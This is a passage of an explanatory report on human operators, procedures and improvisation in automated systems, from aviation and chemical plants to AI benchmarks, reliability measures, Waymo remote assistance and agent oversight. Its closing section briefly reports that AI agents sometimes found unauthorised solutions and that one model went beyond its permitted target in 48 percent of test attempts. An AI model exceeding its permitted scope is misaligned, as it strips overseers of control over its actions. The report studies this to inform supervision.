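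Limits are necessary because firefighters' actions affect one another. If a crew cuts a hole in the roof, the new flow of air can draw flames toward a team inside. The crew can improvise more safely when it knows where the other team is, who commands it and how to reach it by radio. Standardisation makes improvisation easier here because people don't have to work out the basic organisation while also working out a solution.

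This is the best argument that reliability and invention are compatible, but the evidence comes from one department. Bigley and Roberts did not compare it with one that allowed less improvisation, so we can't tell how much the freedom to improvise contributed. Firefighters also regularly handle real emergencies. An operator who has supervised a trouble-free plant for five years has had much less practice at judging when to depart from procedure, so the same structure might not work as well for her.

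### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet shortly after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the aircraft landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

The crew used the checklist for dual-engine failure, which was designed for failures above 20,000 feet, where pilots would have much longer to restart an engine. The first officer began the restart steps, but the pilots completed only about a third of the list. They never reached a step near the end for closing valves and vents below the waterline.

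Almost immediately, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity, although this step came later in the checklist. The NTSB concluded that starting it early was critical because it kept the aircraft supplied with electrical power, which the flight computers needed to help prevent a stall.

The crew therefore used their own judgement to adapt a checklist that only partly fitted, following the useful steps and doing one of them earlier than listed. This involved much less invention than steering United 232 with its throttles, since the pilots had trained for each action separately. The change of order was also fairly safe, because starting the power unit early gave the aircraft another source of power. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island reduced a flow of water that was protecting the core, and the workers at Tokaimura bypassed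 a vessel designed to prevent a chain reaction.

Afterwards, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, which should reduce the next crew's need to improvise. Standardisation and invention can complement each other over the years, even if a crew has to choose between them in the moment.

### Procedures that leave room for invention

An operator needs to know the purpose of a step before she can replace it. If the chemical plant's manual explains that the standby pump is there to keep cooling the vessel, she has a reason to look for another source of water when the pump fails. Stating the purpose also discourages harmful shortcuts. A worker who knows that a narrow column prevents a chain reaction is less likely to see it as just a slow way to mix liquids.

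A procedure should also have stated limits, so that operators know when to stop relying on it. An invented example shows how much those limits can matter. Suppose operators face 10,000 abnormal events, and the procedure covers all but 100 of them. It works in 99 percent of the events it covers and in none of the others. Improvising works in 70 percent of the covered events and 30 percent of the others. Operators recognise 80 of the 100 uncovered events, but they also sometimes depart from the procedure in events it covers.

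| Policy | Covered events in which operators depart | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the procedure | 0 | 199 |
| Depart when it seems wrong, without stated limits | 495 (5%) | about 319 |
| Depart only outside stated limits | about 50 (0.5%) | about 189 |

Improvising prevents 24 failures in the uncovered events under either of the last two policies, but without stated limits it also causes about 144 failures in events that the procedure would usually have handled. Covered events are so common that even a small rate of mistaken departures outweighs the benefit. With these numbers, freedom to depart from the procedure reduces total failures only if operators misjudge fewer than about 0.8 percent of covered events. The calculation counts all failures equally, although a departure that starts a chain reaction is far worse than one that spoils a batch.

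Procedure writers can't foresee every cause of a fault, but they can state a procedure's limits in terms of symptoms. They might write in the plant's manual that the procedure no longer applies if the flow has not recovered two minutes after the pump starts. This would alert the operator regardless of whether the cause was a clogged strainer or something nobody had thought of. With a similar warning, the crew at Three Mile Island could have known not to trust the pressurizer level while the pressure was falling. After the accident, American nuclear plants adopted symptom-based emergency procedures, which direct operators to restore functions such as core cooling even if they have not identified the fault.

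An operator who knows a procedure's purpose and sees that she is outside its limits still needs authority to act. In Daeunert's *Staying on Top of Automation* (2024), a former safety manager of Frankfurt's control tower describes an imaginary operator whose computer recommends something dangerous. If the result is bad, her managers ask why she ignored her experience if she followed the recommendation, or why she ignored an expensive system if she rejected it. When managers judge her only by the outcome, she can't know beforehand what she is allowed to do.

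An organisation can decide in advance how much operators may improvise at each step. The chemical plant might let the operator on duty use any source of cooling water once the standard steps have failed, but forbid her to disable a relief valve without a second person's agreement. It should also require her to report what she did. Engineers can then test a useful improvisation and add it to the manual, or stop a dangerous one before it becomes routine, as the use of buckets did at Tokaimura.

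## What helps operators keep and use their inventiveness?

An operator can make little use of permission to improvise if she no longer understands the plant, or if she notices a fault only two minutes before the vessel overheats. Remedies can help her keep her knowledge, stay attentive, think of more options or gain time. Most experiments on these remedies used familiar kinds of faults, and very few required people to work out something they had never learned.

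### Regular practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. In the chemical plant, the operator might run the cooling valve herself for half an hour each evening. She would see how quickly the temperature responds to the flow, and if the strainer was clogging, she would notice having to keep opening the valve.

Where a plant can't allow this, operators need a simulator. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators can learn fast, accurate reactions only on one that closely matches the real plant. Still pictures of the control panel are enough for learning to spot faults that show in steady readings, provided that operators have time to wait for those readings. They need a simulator with changing readings to learn to spot faults that appear as changes over time.

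Learning to recognise known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones, and instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies. An instructor can choose an improbable fault that the trainee has never heard of and let her practise solving it with the information available. In the chemical plant, the instructor could block the strainer, disable the standby pump and see what she comes up with. Each fault works only once per operator, so the instructor needs a large supply.

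Bainbridge suggested hands-on control as a topic for discussion but did not test it. Practice may also do little good without feedback. In Volz's flight-planning experiment, even the students who always calculated by hand got worse when nobody told them about their mistakes. Bainbridge thought the plants that run best might need to invest the most in training, since their operators get the least practice from real disturbances.

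### Varied training

Airline pilots' regular checks use standardised scenarios, and airlines can make the training for these checks just as predictable. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure practises responding to it, but not working out what has failed.

In 2018, a Dutch team that had earlier studied how pilots recover from an unexpected stall tested an alternative. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them did not normally fly. When one engine loses power, the other pushes the nose sideways and rolls the aircraft. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons, the surfaces that control roll, but both become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer counter full power from a single engine.

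Each pilot practised 14 short runs with either an engine failure or a rudder failure. For ten pilots, the instructors mixed the types of run and varied the wind, the timing and sometimes the side of the failure. They told these pilots beforehand only that something would go wrong. The other ten knew which failure was coming and repeated nearly identical runs. Both groups learned about the minimum speed and steering with uneven engine power.

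In the main test, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power during take-off. Later the rudder lost most of its effect, and the pilots had to land. They had practised each failure separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
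| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. The approximate 95 percent interval for the difference in successful landings is 27 to 86 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

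This experiment comes closer to testing creative problem solving than the others described here, because the pilots had to combine what they knew to make a landing that no instructor had taught them. The task also resembles the problem the crew of United 232 faced, though the pilots in the experiment had already learned that engine power can steer an aircraft.

The benefit of varied practice may not extend to unrelated problems. Before the main test, all the pilots faced a fault unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low. Those with varied practice identified the fault in an average of 118 seconds, and the others in 136 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant, although the sample may have been too small to detect a useful effect. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how thrust and speed interact rather than how to handle surprises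 in general. An airline would therefore have to choose which principles to teach, and pilots may need one it left out to handle an unforeseen fault.

Varied practice took no more flying time than predictable practice, about 30 minutes for each group. But pilots in the varied group were slower to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the training by how smoothly the sessions went would probably prefer predictable practice. The pilots were tested immediately after practice, so the results don't show whether the advantage would last through years of supervising.

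### Experience with automation that fails

Training can also teach operators that the automation is sometimes wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people need to experience this or whether a warning is enough. Twenty-three engineering students (after one exclusion) supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something failed, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, where it missed two of ten faults.

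In the test, the aid correctly handled nine faults before it missed one. It later missed another.

| Behaviour in the test | Warned only | Warned and saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Participants with experience handled the first miss much better than those who had only received a warning. By the second miss, the warned participants did nearly as well, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first.

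The training did not help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. About 74 percent of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Similarly, pilots in the flight-planning experiment examined the weather and still chose the computer's poor route. Some of the same researchers had found the reverse in an earlier experiment. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the alarm was silent.

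Operators therefore seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed, so trainers would have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately. In another process-control experiment, 45 people took the test a week after training, and those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

An experiment with 40 people casts more doubt on the method. They trained for three hours on a process-control system that was either completely reliable or right half the time, and were later tested for two and a half hours with the system either completely reliable or right 60 percent of the time. The training had little effect on how well they performed or how closely they checked the system.

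These results need not conflict with those of Bahner and colleagues. If people learn from the first failure they meet, a test with many failures will mostly measure what they learned during the test. But an operator may face only one serious failure in ten years, so how they respond to the first failure matters most.

The training is fairly cheap in a simulator, but Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often on a working plant, because operators would stop trusting it. Bahner and colleagues' participants had also learned to diagnose faults by hand in a four-hour session, so the test showed whether they would notice a problem and check the diagnosis, not whether they could devise a new remedy.

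### Sharing the task

Another way to keep operators attentive is to return a task to them from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants steered and managed fuel in a simulated flight while a computer monitored the engines. They also had to notice when the computer failed, but they usually missed these failures during the first 40 minutes.

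One group then monitored the engines without the computer for ten minutes before it took over again. In a second group, the computer returned the task only to participants who had been monitoring poorly. In a comparison group, the task stayed automated throughout. The first two groups detected significantly more failures in the rest of the session than they had before.

*Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* describes a similar experiment with 54 students and less encouraging results. The students detected more malfunctions while they had manual control, but the improvement did not carry over when automation resumed. With nine students in each of six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Handing a task back to people does seem to make them attentive while they are doing it. It is unclear whether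 ten minutes of manual work leads to another half hour of good monitoring, so an airline or plant should not count on it.

Designers also have to decide whether the person or the computer changes the degree of automation. In an experiment with 36 people, some could change it themselves, while for others the computer changed it in response either to events or to their performance. None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance, but people who controlled the switching managed the process more actively. Bainbridge noted that under any arrangement the person must know which tasks the computer is handling, or the two will be like a team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

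Designers can leave decisions permanently with the operator and automate the actions that follow, instead of switching tasks back and forth between the operator and the computer. The chemical-plant operator would choose between opening the valve further and starting the standby pump, and the computer would carry out her choice. She would have to think about the state of the plant all day, but she wouldn't need to turn valves.

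Lackman and Söderlund favour this division because of an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which teams drawn from 20 engineering students ran a simulated nuclear control room. The students were most aware of the situation when they took part in decisions. They were less aware when the computer did everything, or so little that they had no time to think. Real operators may want the same arrangement. In the 40-person experiment, most participants chose a setting that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them.

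Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a related benefit in simulated air traffic control, where people who had been working with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts between aircraft that the automation had failed to prevent. But in all these experiments, the participants only had to detect a failure or resume a task they knew. The main drawback of less automation is lost speed, since a computer can often make a routine decision before a person has finished reading the screen.

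### Displays that show how the process works

A written procedure gives an operator steps to follow, whereas the displays that Vicente and Rasmussen proposed under the name ecological interface design show her the physical limits within which any solution must work. For the chemical plant, one of those limits is the heat balance:

heat removed = flow of water × specific heat of water × rise in water temperature

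The specific heat of water is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1 °C, about 4.2 kilojoules. Suppose the vessel needs 60 litres of cooling water a minute, or about one kilogram a second, and the water warms by 10 °C on its way through. The water then removes about 42 kilowatts of heat. If the screen shows this figure beside the heat that the reaction produces, the operator can see that the vessel needs some way of losing 42 kilowatts, whether or not the water comes from the pump, and can more easily think of using the fire hose.

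The same screen could compare the actual flow with the flow that the valve opening should produce. In the earlier example, the valve is 75 percent open after four hours of clogging and the flow is still 60 litres a minute. With a clean strainer, that opening would deliver 75 litres. The 15-litre gap is a sign that something is blocking the water, four hours before the controller runs out of capacity, and an operator could recognise it without having seen a clogged strainer before.

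Vicente and his students later compared displays of this kind with conventional ones on a simulated plant that stored and heated water. The new displays generally made little difference in normal running but helped people diagnose faults, as a remedy meant for unusual situations should. However, faults such as leaks upset the balance of water or heat that these displays are built to show. The displays may help less with faults that involve relationships their designers did not understand or quantities the plant does not measure.

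People remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. Bainbridge therefore speculated that an operator may learn less about how a process works if the display is so clear that she can take it in without thinking. The best display for reacting quickly might then be the wrong one for building knowledge.

Bainbridge was more definite about practical problems. A display designed for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop, and an operator who has always used computer-generated displays is in trouble if they disappear in an emergency. One proposal was to wire instruments for the most important readings directly to the plant and use the computer for detail. She also wanted operators to see abnormal readings from other parts of the plant without leaving the screen they were working on. Otherwise, an operator who thinks the pump has failed might never see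 the pressure reading that points to the strainer.

### Advice that comes after the operator's own plan

Computer advice can slow an operator down and deprive her of practice. Bainbridge noted that people react less fluently when they follow advice than when they work out the sequence of actions themselves. If the operator only carries out the computer's instructions, a machine could do the job more reliably.

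With a critiquing tool, the operator forms a plan first, and the computer then comments on it. In the chemical plant, she might enter a plan to start the standby pump, and the computer would warn her that the pump draws water through the same clogged strainer. She would start from her own view of the problem, and the computer would catch her mistake without giving her a finished answer to rely on.

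Guerlain and colleagues tested a tool of this kind in 1999 with medical technologists who identify antibodies in blood. Those who received its criticism made fewer mistakes. This is good evidence that criticism can improve skilled work, but the task has known methods and correct answers, so the technologists did not have to invent a method.

A critic can also discourage a good idea if it shares the weaknesses of the planning program it replaces. In the third case of the flight-planning experiment, the computer treated the storm forecast as certain. As a critic, it would have flagged the sensible western route for forecast turbulence and found no problem with the eastern one. The pilots might still have benefited from starting with a route of their own. A critic in the chemical plant might flag the fire hose only because its designers had never listed hoses as a source of cooling water. It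 would be more useful if it could flag an idea as outside its knowledge base instead of as wrong.

Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, tried a less strict order, in which either the pilot or the computer could begin planning a helicopter mission with several drones, because designers can seldom know in advance which will be better at a given part of the problem. Eight German army pilots used the planner in a simulator and mostly found its advice more useful than hindering. The evidence is mainly the opinions of these few pilots, and it does not show whether they considered more plans than they would have alone.

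The design of automatic checks also affects what an operator can try. Many systems block particular actions, such as opening one valve while another is shut. Bainbridge preferred checks on the effects of actions, except where a fixed sequence is essential, because these checks don't depend on how the operator reaches her goal. For example, a computer that blocks any unlisted source of cooling water rules out the fire hose, whereas an alarm that sounds when the vessel's temperature or pressure gets too high would let her use the hose and still warn her if it wasn't working.

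### Time and physical means

Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly a process becomes dangerous. If stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can safely run for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and stop it herself. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the possible harm is unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Between these cases, operators can sometimes gain time with a response practised until they can do it without thinking. They need frequent practice on an accurate simulator, and someone must have foreseen every category of failure the response has to cover.

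The 30-minute respite in nuclear design, during which automatic systems handle a foreseen event alone, also gives operators time. Lackman and Söderlund add that operators must be able to follow what the automatic systems are doing and what effect they have. Otherwise, they would begin work half an hour later knowing little more than at the start.

A hypothetical example shows how much the extra time can help. Suppose an operator needs five minutes to think of a response and try it, and each attempt has a 20 percent chance of working. In ten minutes she can make two attempts, so her chance of success is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. With another half hour she can make eight in all, and her chance rises to 83 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because people under pressure tend to keep trying variations of one idea, and a failed attempt can make matters worse.

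Operators also need equipment they can use when automatic systems fail. Automatic equipment and the controls for overriding it may depend on the same electricity or compressed air. The operators at Vandellòs and Forsmark relied on manual controls that still worked after the automatic ones had failed. Lackman and Söderlund recommend keeping manual options like these, along with simple equipment such as torches and portable fire extinguishers. These tools suit unforeseen situations because they have many uses. Nobody has tested in an experiment how much they help.

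Designers have also had reasons to take such means away. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, nuclear plants tended to automate more and give operators fewer ways to stop automatic safety functions. At a Swedish plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited, operators could not intervene at all in most of these functions. This would have protected the core at Three Mile Island, where the operators reduced the flow of emergency water. But it would also have kept a crew from stopping a safety function that was doing harm. A plant can reduce this conflict by making it easy to add cooling by hand and hard to remove it, since adding cooling is less often a dangerous mistake.

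### When remedies conflict

Practice in manual control makes routine operation less reliable, and its main benefit may never become visible. Suppose the temperature in the chemical plant strays out of range once every 1,000 hours under computer control and once every 100 hours under manual control. If the plant runs 8,000 hours a year and operators take over for half an hour in each eight-hour shift, they control it for 500 hours a year, and the number of deviations rises from 8 to 12.5 a year.

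Suppose that a novel emergency occurs once in 20 years and that practice raises an operator's chance of handling it from 30 to 50 percent. The practice would prevent one accident per century and cause 450 small deviations. If a deviation spoils a batch worth a few thousand euros and an accident would destroy the plant, the practice is well worth it. But a manager will see four or five extra spoiled batches every year and will probably retire before the practice prevents an accident. A simulator avoids the spoiled batches, but it takes operators away from their work, and they can learn from it only what its builders knew about the plant.

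Other remedies interfere with each other. More automation can give an operator time in an emergency but less practice beforehand. A tool that gives advice only after she has made a plan protects her own thinking, but it wastes time if the fault is common and the computer already has the remedy stored. Designers could have the tool recommend tested procedures immediately for faults it recognises and otherwise wait for her plan. This would still fail when the computer misidentified a new fault as a familiar one.

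Remedies that add effort also depend on people being willing to make that effort. In an early study quoted by Bainbridge, people let the computer assign most tasks when the workload was light, even though they had time to practise. They often overrode it when the workload was heavy and its help would have been most useful. Similarly, few of the airline pilots in a study by Casner and colleagues practised flying without the autopilot and flight director.

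Making such practice compulsory doesn't ensure that operators think. An operator who has to enter a plan before the computer will comment may type the same plan every time, just as she can fill in a log without noticing the numbers. If the extra step holds up production, somebody may turn it off. To detect both problems, organisations could record when people disable the tool and how often its criticism changes a plan. They would also need to set exercises in which the operator's usual plan doesn't work, so that she has a reason to think of another.

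## Do current AI systems still need people for new situations?

The argument for keeping an operator depends on machines being reliable and people being inventive. Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951 that future machines might not fit their comparison, and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 do not fit either half of it well. The best of them can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions, a task that would have gone to people under the 1951 list. But they are less consistent than the chemical plant's cooling controller, because the same model may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

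Most of these systems use a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text and then train further to reason through problems. An AI agent connects such a model to tools so that it can run programs, edit files or send messages over many steps without a person choosing each step.

### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of small computer games that tests how well a player copes with the unfamiliar. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to experiment to learn how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

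The foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores private, and it deliberately made them unlike the public games, which developers could train on. The foundation had learned from its earlier puzzles that privacy alone was not enough. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on those earlier puzzles, the model used the correct number codes for the colours, although the instructions had not mentioned them. The model had probably seen many similar puzzles in training.

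A machine's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs:

score = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the machine took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the machine takes 40, it scores 25 percent. The foundation stops the machine once it has used five times the human number, so any success earns at least about 4 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

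When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 percent. A model that completed only the easy first level of each five-level game, as efficiently as people did, would have scored nearly 7 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent under the standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra's score of about 63 percent reflects both the levels it completed and how efficiently it played, so it is not the share of games it solved. A machine that completed every level but used 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score about the same. The foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded, but found that leading models usually played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out a game. Most of the missing 37 percent therefore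 probably came from levels that Astra never completed.

People can solve 100 percent of the games, but any one person may not solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on first sight. Many games had six or more solvers, but a person chosen at random might have had only about a 20 percent chance of solving one of the hardest. A plant with one operator on the night shift depends on that operator's ability, and can't assume she would be one of the two who succeeded.

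### Two scores for one model

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same private games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's action back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and a process called compaction condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

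| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping the earlier reasoning mattered more than the amount of reasoning at each step. With the Standard harness, the model is like an operator whose shift ends after every action and who can leave only notes for the next operator. Bainbridge's operators came to the control room early to learn what the process had been doing, and playing the games seems to require a similar understanding of what has already happened.

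Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. When OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol completed all six levels.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same comparison before pointing this out. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

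In November, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize confirmed the result, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), from the Brazilian technology site TecStudio. TecStudio did not name the harness used. The improvement over the earlier Astra was 0.1 points if it was the Provider Adapter and 37 points if it was the Standard harness.

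People no longer have a clear advantage in these games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. But the 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human participants received about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### How the games differ from an emergency

A machine that completes an unfamiliar game has solved a problem creatively in the sense used here, though in a very small world. It would be unreasonable to dismiss this because a computer did it, or to keep assuming that a situation needs a person just because it is unfamiliar.

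Even so, these games leave out much of what made the fire hose a good idea. In the chemical plant, the operator had to think of an action that was not on the control panel. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has the full list of actions from the start, and the difficulty is finding out what they do. Each game is also a finite automaton of the kind Hollnagel and Dekker described, with fixed states and inputs, so systematic exploration can reveal its rules. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have deterministic mechanics and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

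The games also make it safe to experiment. Nothing changes until the player acts, many games let the player undo a move, and a failed attempt harms nobody. The operator of an overheating vessel cannot undo a mistake, and the temperature rises while she thinks. An AI system could still help her by reasoning quickly about the readings, but it would have to do so without trying each valve to see what happens.

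Help from people can also hide how narrow a machine's ability is. In tests before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games. With one such harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but it scored 0 on another game with or without the harness. The researchers had extended the system's design envelope to only one of the two games. The official test excludes harnesses built specially for these games. But a company that installs an AI system in a plant will build a similar harness, with descriptions of the equipment and lists of permitted actions, and good results on the faults it tested may not carry over to new ones.

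### Open problems in mathematics and research

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of invention, because nobody knows the answers. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that if no single link holds two parts of a network together, then some collection of loops in the network uses every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s.

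A new proof is a stronger example of invention than a completed game. But other people or a proof-checking program can examine every step of a proof before anyone relies on it, which is rarely possible with an emergency response. If nine out of ten attempts at a proof are worthless, a mathematician can discard them and keep the tenth. An operator with 15 minutes can't try ten ways of cooling a vessel, and may have no way to tell which would work.

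Research is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether a question was worth asking and whether the evidence answers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two papers not yet published to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

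Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Both models were also older than Astra. But in these cases the agents could carry out technical work without step-by-step instructions and still not produce something an expert would accept. A person supervising such work may therefore be needed mainly to decide whether the experiments mean anything, rather than to help run them.

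### Able to do it, but not every time

Success on a hard task shows that a system can do it, but a supervisor also needs to know how often it will succeed. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures both by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to a model. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is the length it completes 80 percent of the time.

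In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes. For it to succeed 80 percent of the time, the tasks had to be less than a tenth as long, at 27 minutes. Both estimates used the same set of tasks. The first is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

METR gets these figures by fitting a curve to the results. In simplified form, it is:

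P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.58. If the curve held at higher levels of success, the model would reach 95 percent only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. This figure is an extrapolation, because METR had too little data to measure such high reliability directly, but it suggests that reliability may improve slowly.

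Newer models can do much longer tasks. By May 2026, METR had estimated the 50 percent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considered its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. But a plant manager can't determine from a longer 50 percent horizon alone how short a task must be before she can leave it unattended.

A horizon also averages over different tasks. A success rate of 50 percent could mean that the model succeeds on half its attempts at each task, or that it always completes half the tasks and always fails the rest. A supervisor can handle the second pattern by learning which tasks to withhold from the model. The first is harder to manage because one success at a task is a poor guide to whether the model will succeed at it again.

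Repeated attempts help to tell these patterns apart. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model had been correct on all five attempts for 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and spreadsheet work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). One task was to use the expenditure reports of California's Medicaid programme to work out what it spent on medical transport.

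The average accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5 percent, if the model never answered any of the other questions correctly, and 92.5 percent, if it got each of them right four times out of five. If every question were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, the accuracy would be about 91 percent, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625.

An analyst could use this inconsistency to find mistakes by running the model five times and checking only the questions on which the answers differed. She would still miss any question that the model got wrong in the same way every time. Errors that change between runs are variance, like those of the operator's hand, and errors that repeat are bias, like those of the faulty valve controller. An AI agent can have plenty of both. This method doesn't work for actions that change the plant, because an operator can't run the same emergency five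 times.

TecStudio passed on user complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupted long tasks with odd questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret and repeated steps in a loop. These complaints don't measure how common the problems were, since satisfied users have less reason to write. But the same model scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so a system may be very good at unfamiliar puzzles and still need someone to notice when it is repeating itself.

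### When a whole fleet asks for help

Self-driving taxis depend on people for some unusual situations. Waymo runs such taxis in several American cities. When a car's software can't reliably interpret a scene, such as which lanes a set of traffic cones has closed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. The assistant doesn't normally steer the car. The software decides how to use the advice and continues to drive.

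This arrangement makes good use of a person's ordinary knowledge, because the assistant has seen many closed lanes even though the scene may be new to the car. It also spares her hours of watching a car that needs no help. But she doesn't know the situation until she receives the question, so the car must be able to wait safely while she works out what is happening.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's designers had foreseen dark traffic lights, and its cars normally treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm this. Waymo stated that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the requests for confirmation came in a spike. Staff fell behind, and some of the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

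Such a system can suddenly become overloaded. Suppose ten remote assistants serve 1,000 cars and take 30 seconds to answer each request. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once every two hours. The assistants receive 500 requests an hour and could answer 1,200, so hardly any car has to wait.

During a power cut, each car stops with a question after every six minutes of driving. The ten assistants can still release only 1,200 cars an hour, so at any moment about 120 cars are moving, 10 are getting an answer and 870 are waiting. The average wait is about 44 minutes. Either doubling the number of assistants or halving how often the cars ask would get about 240 cars moving.

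None of the questions in San Francisco required invention, and the assistants probably found most of them easy, but the assistants were short of time. A company that plans its staffing from the average number of requests assumes that cars get into difficulty independently, but a power cut, flood or software fault affects many of them at once. The company may therefore have too few staff in the situations it keeps them for.

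Waymo responded by planning software that tells its cars about an outage, so that they need fewer confirmations from staff to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This is sensible and follows the usual pattern in automation, in which engineers turn a situation that needed people into a routine one. The next unforeseen event will again create situations that the cars can't handle alone, and the staff who help them may by then be fewer and less practised.

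### Overseeing an agent

Supervising an AI agent is a less clearly defined job than remote assistance. The agent may ask its supervisor for permission to delete a file or run a program, but it may also do something wrong without asking. Agents in 2026 sometimes found solutions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model went beyond its permitted target in 48 percent of test attempts. A supervisor may therefore have to judge the agent's solutions as well as devise her own.

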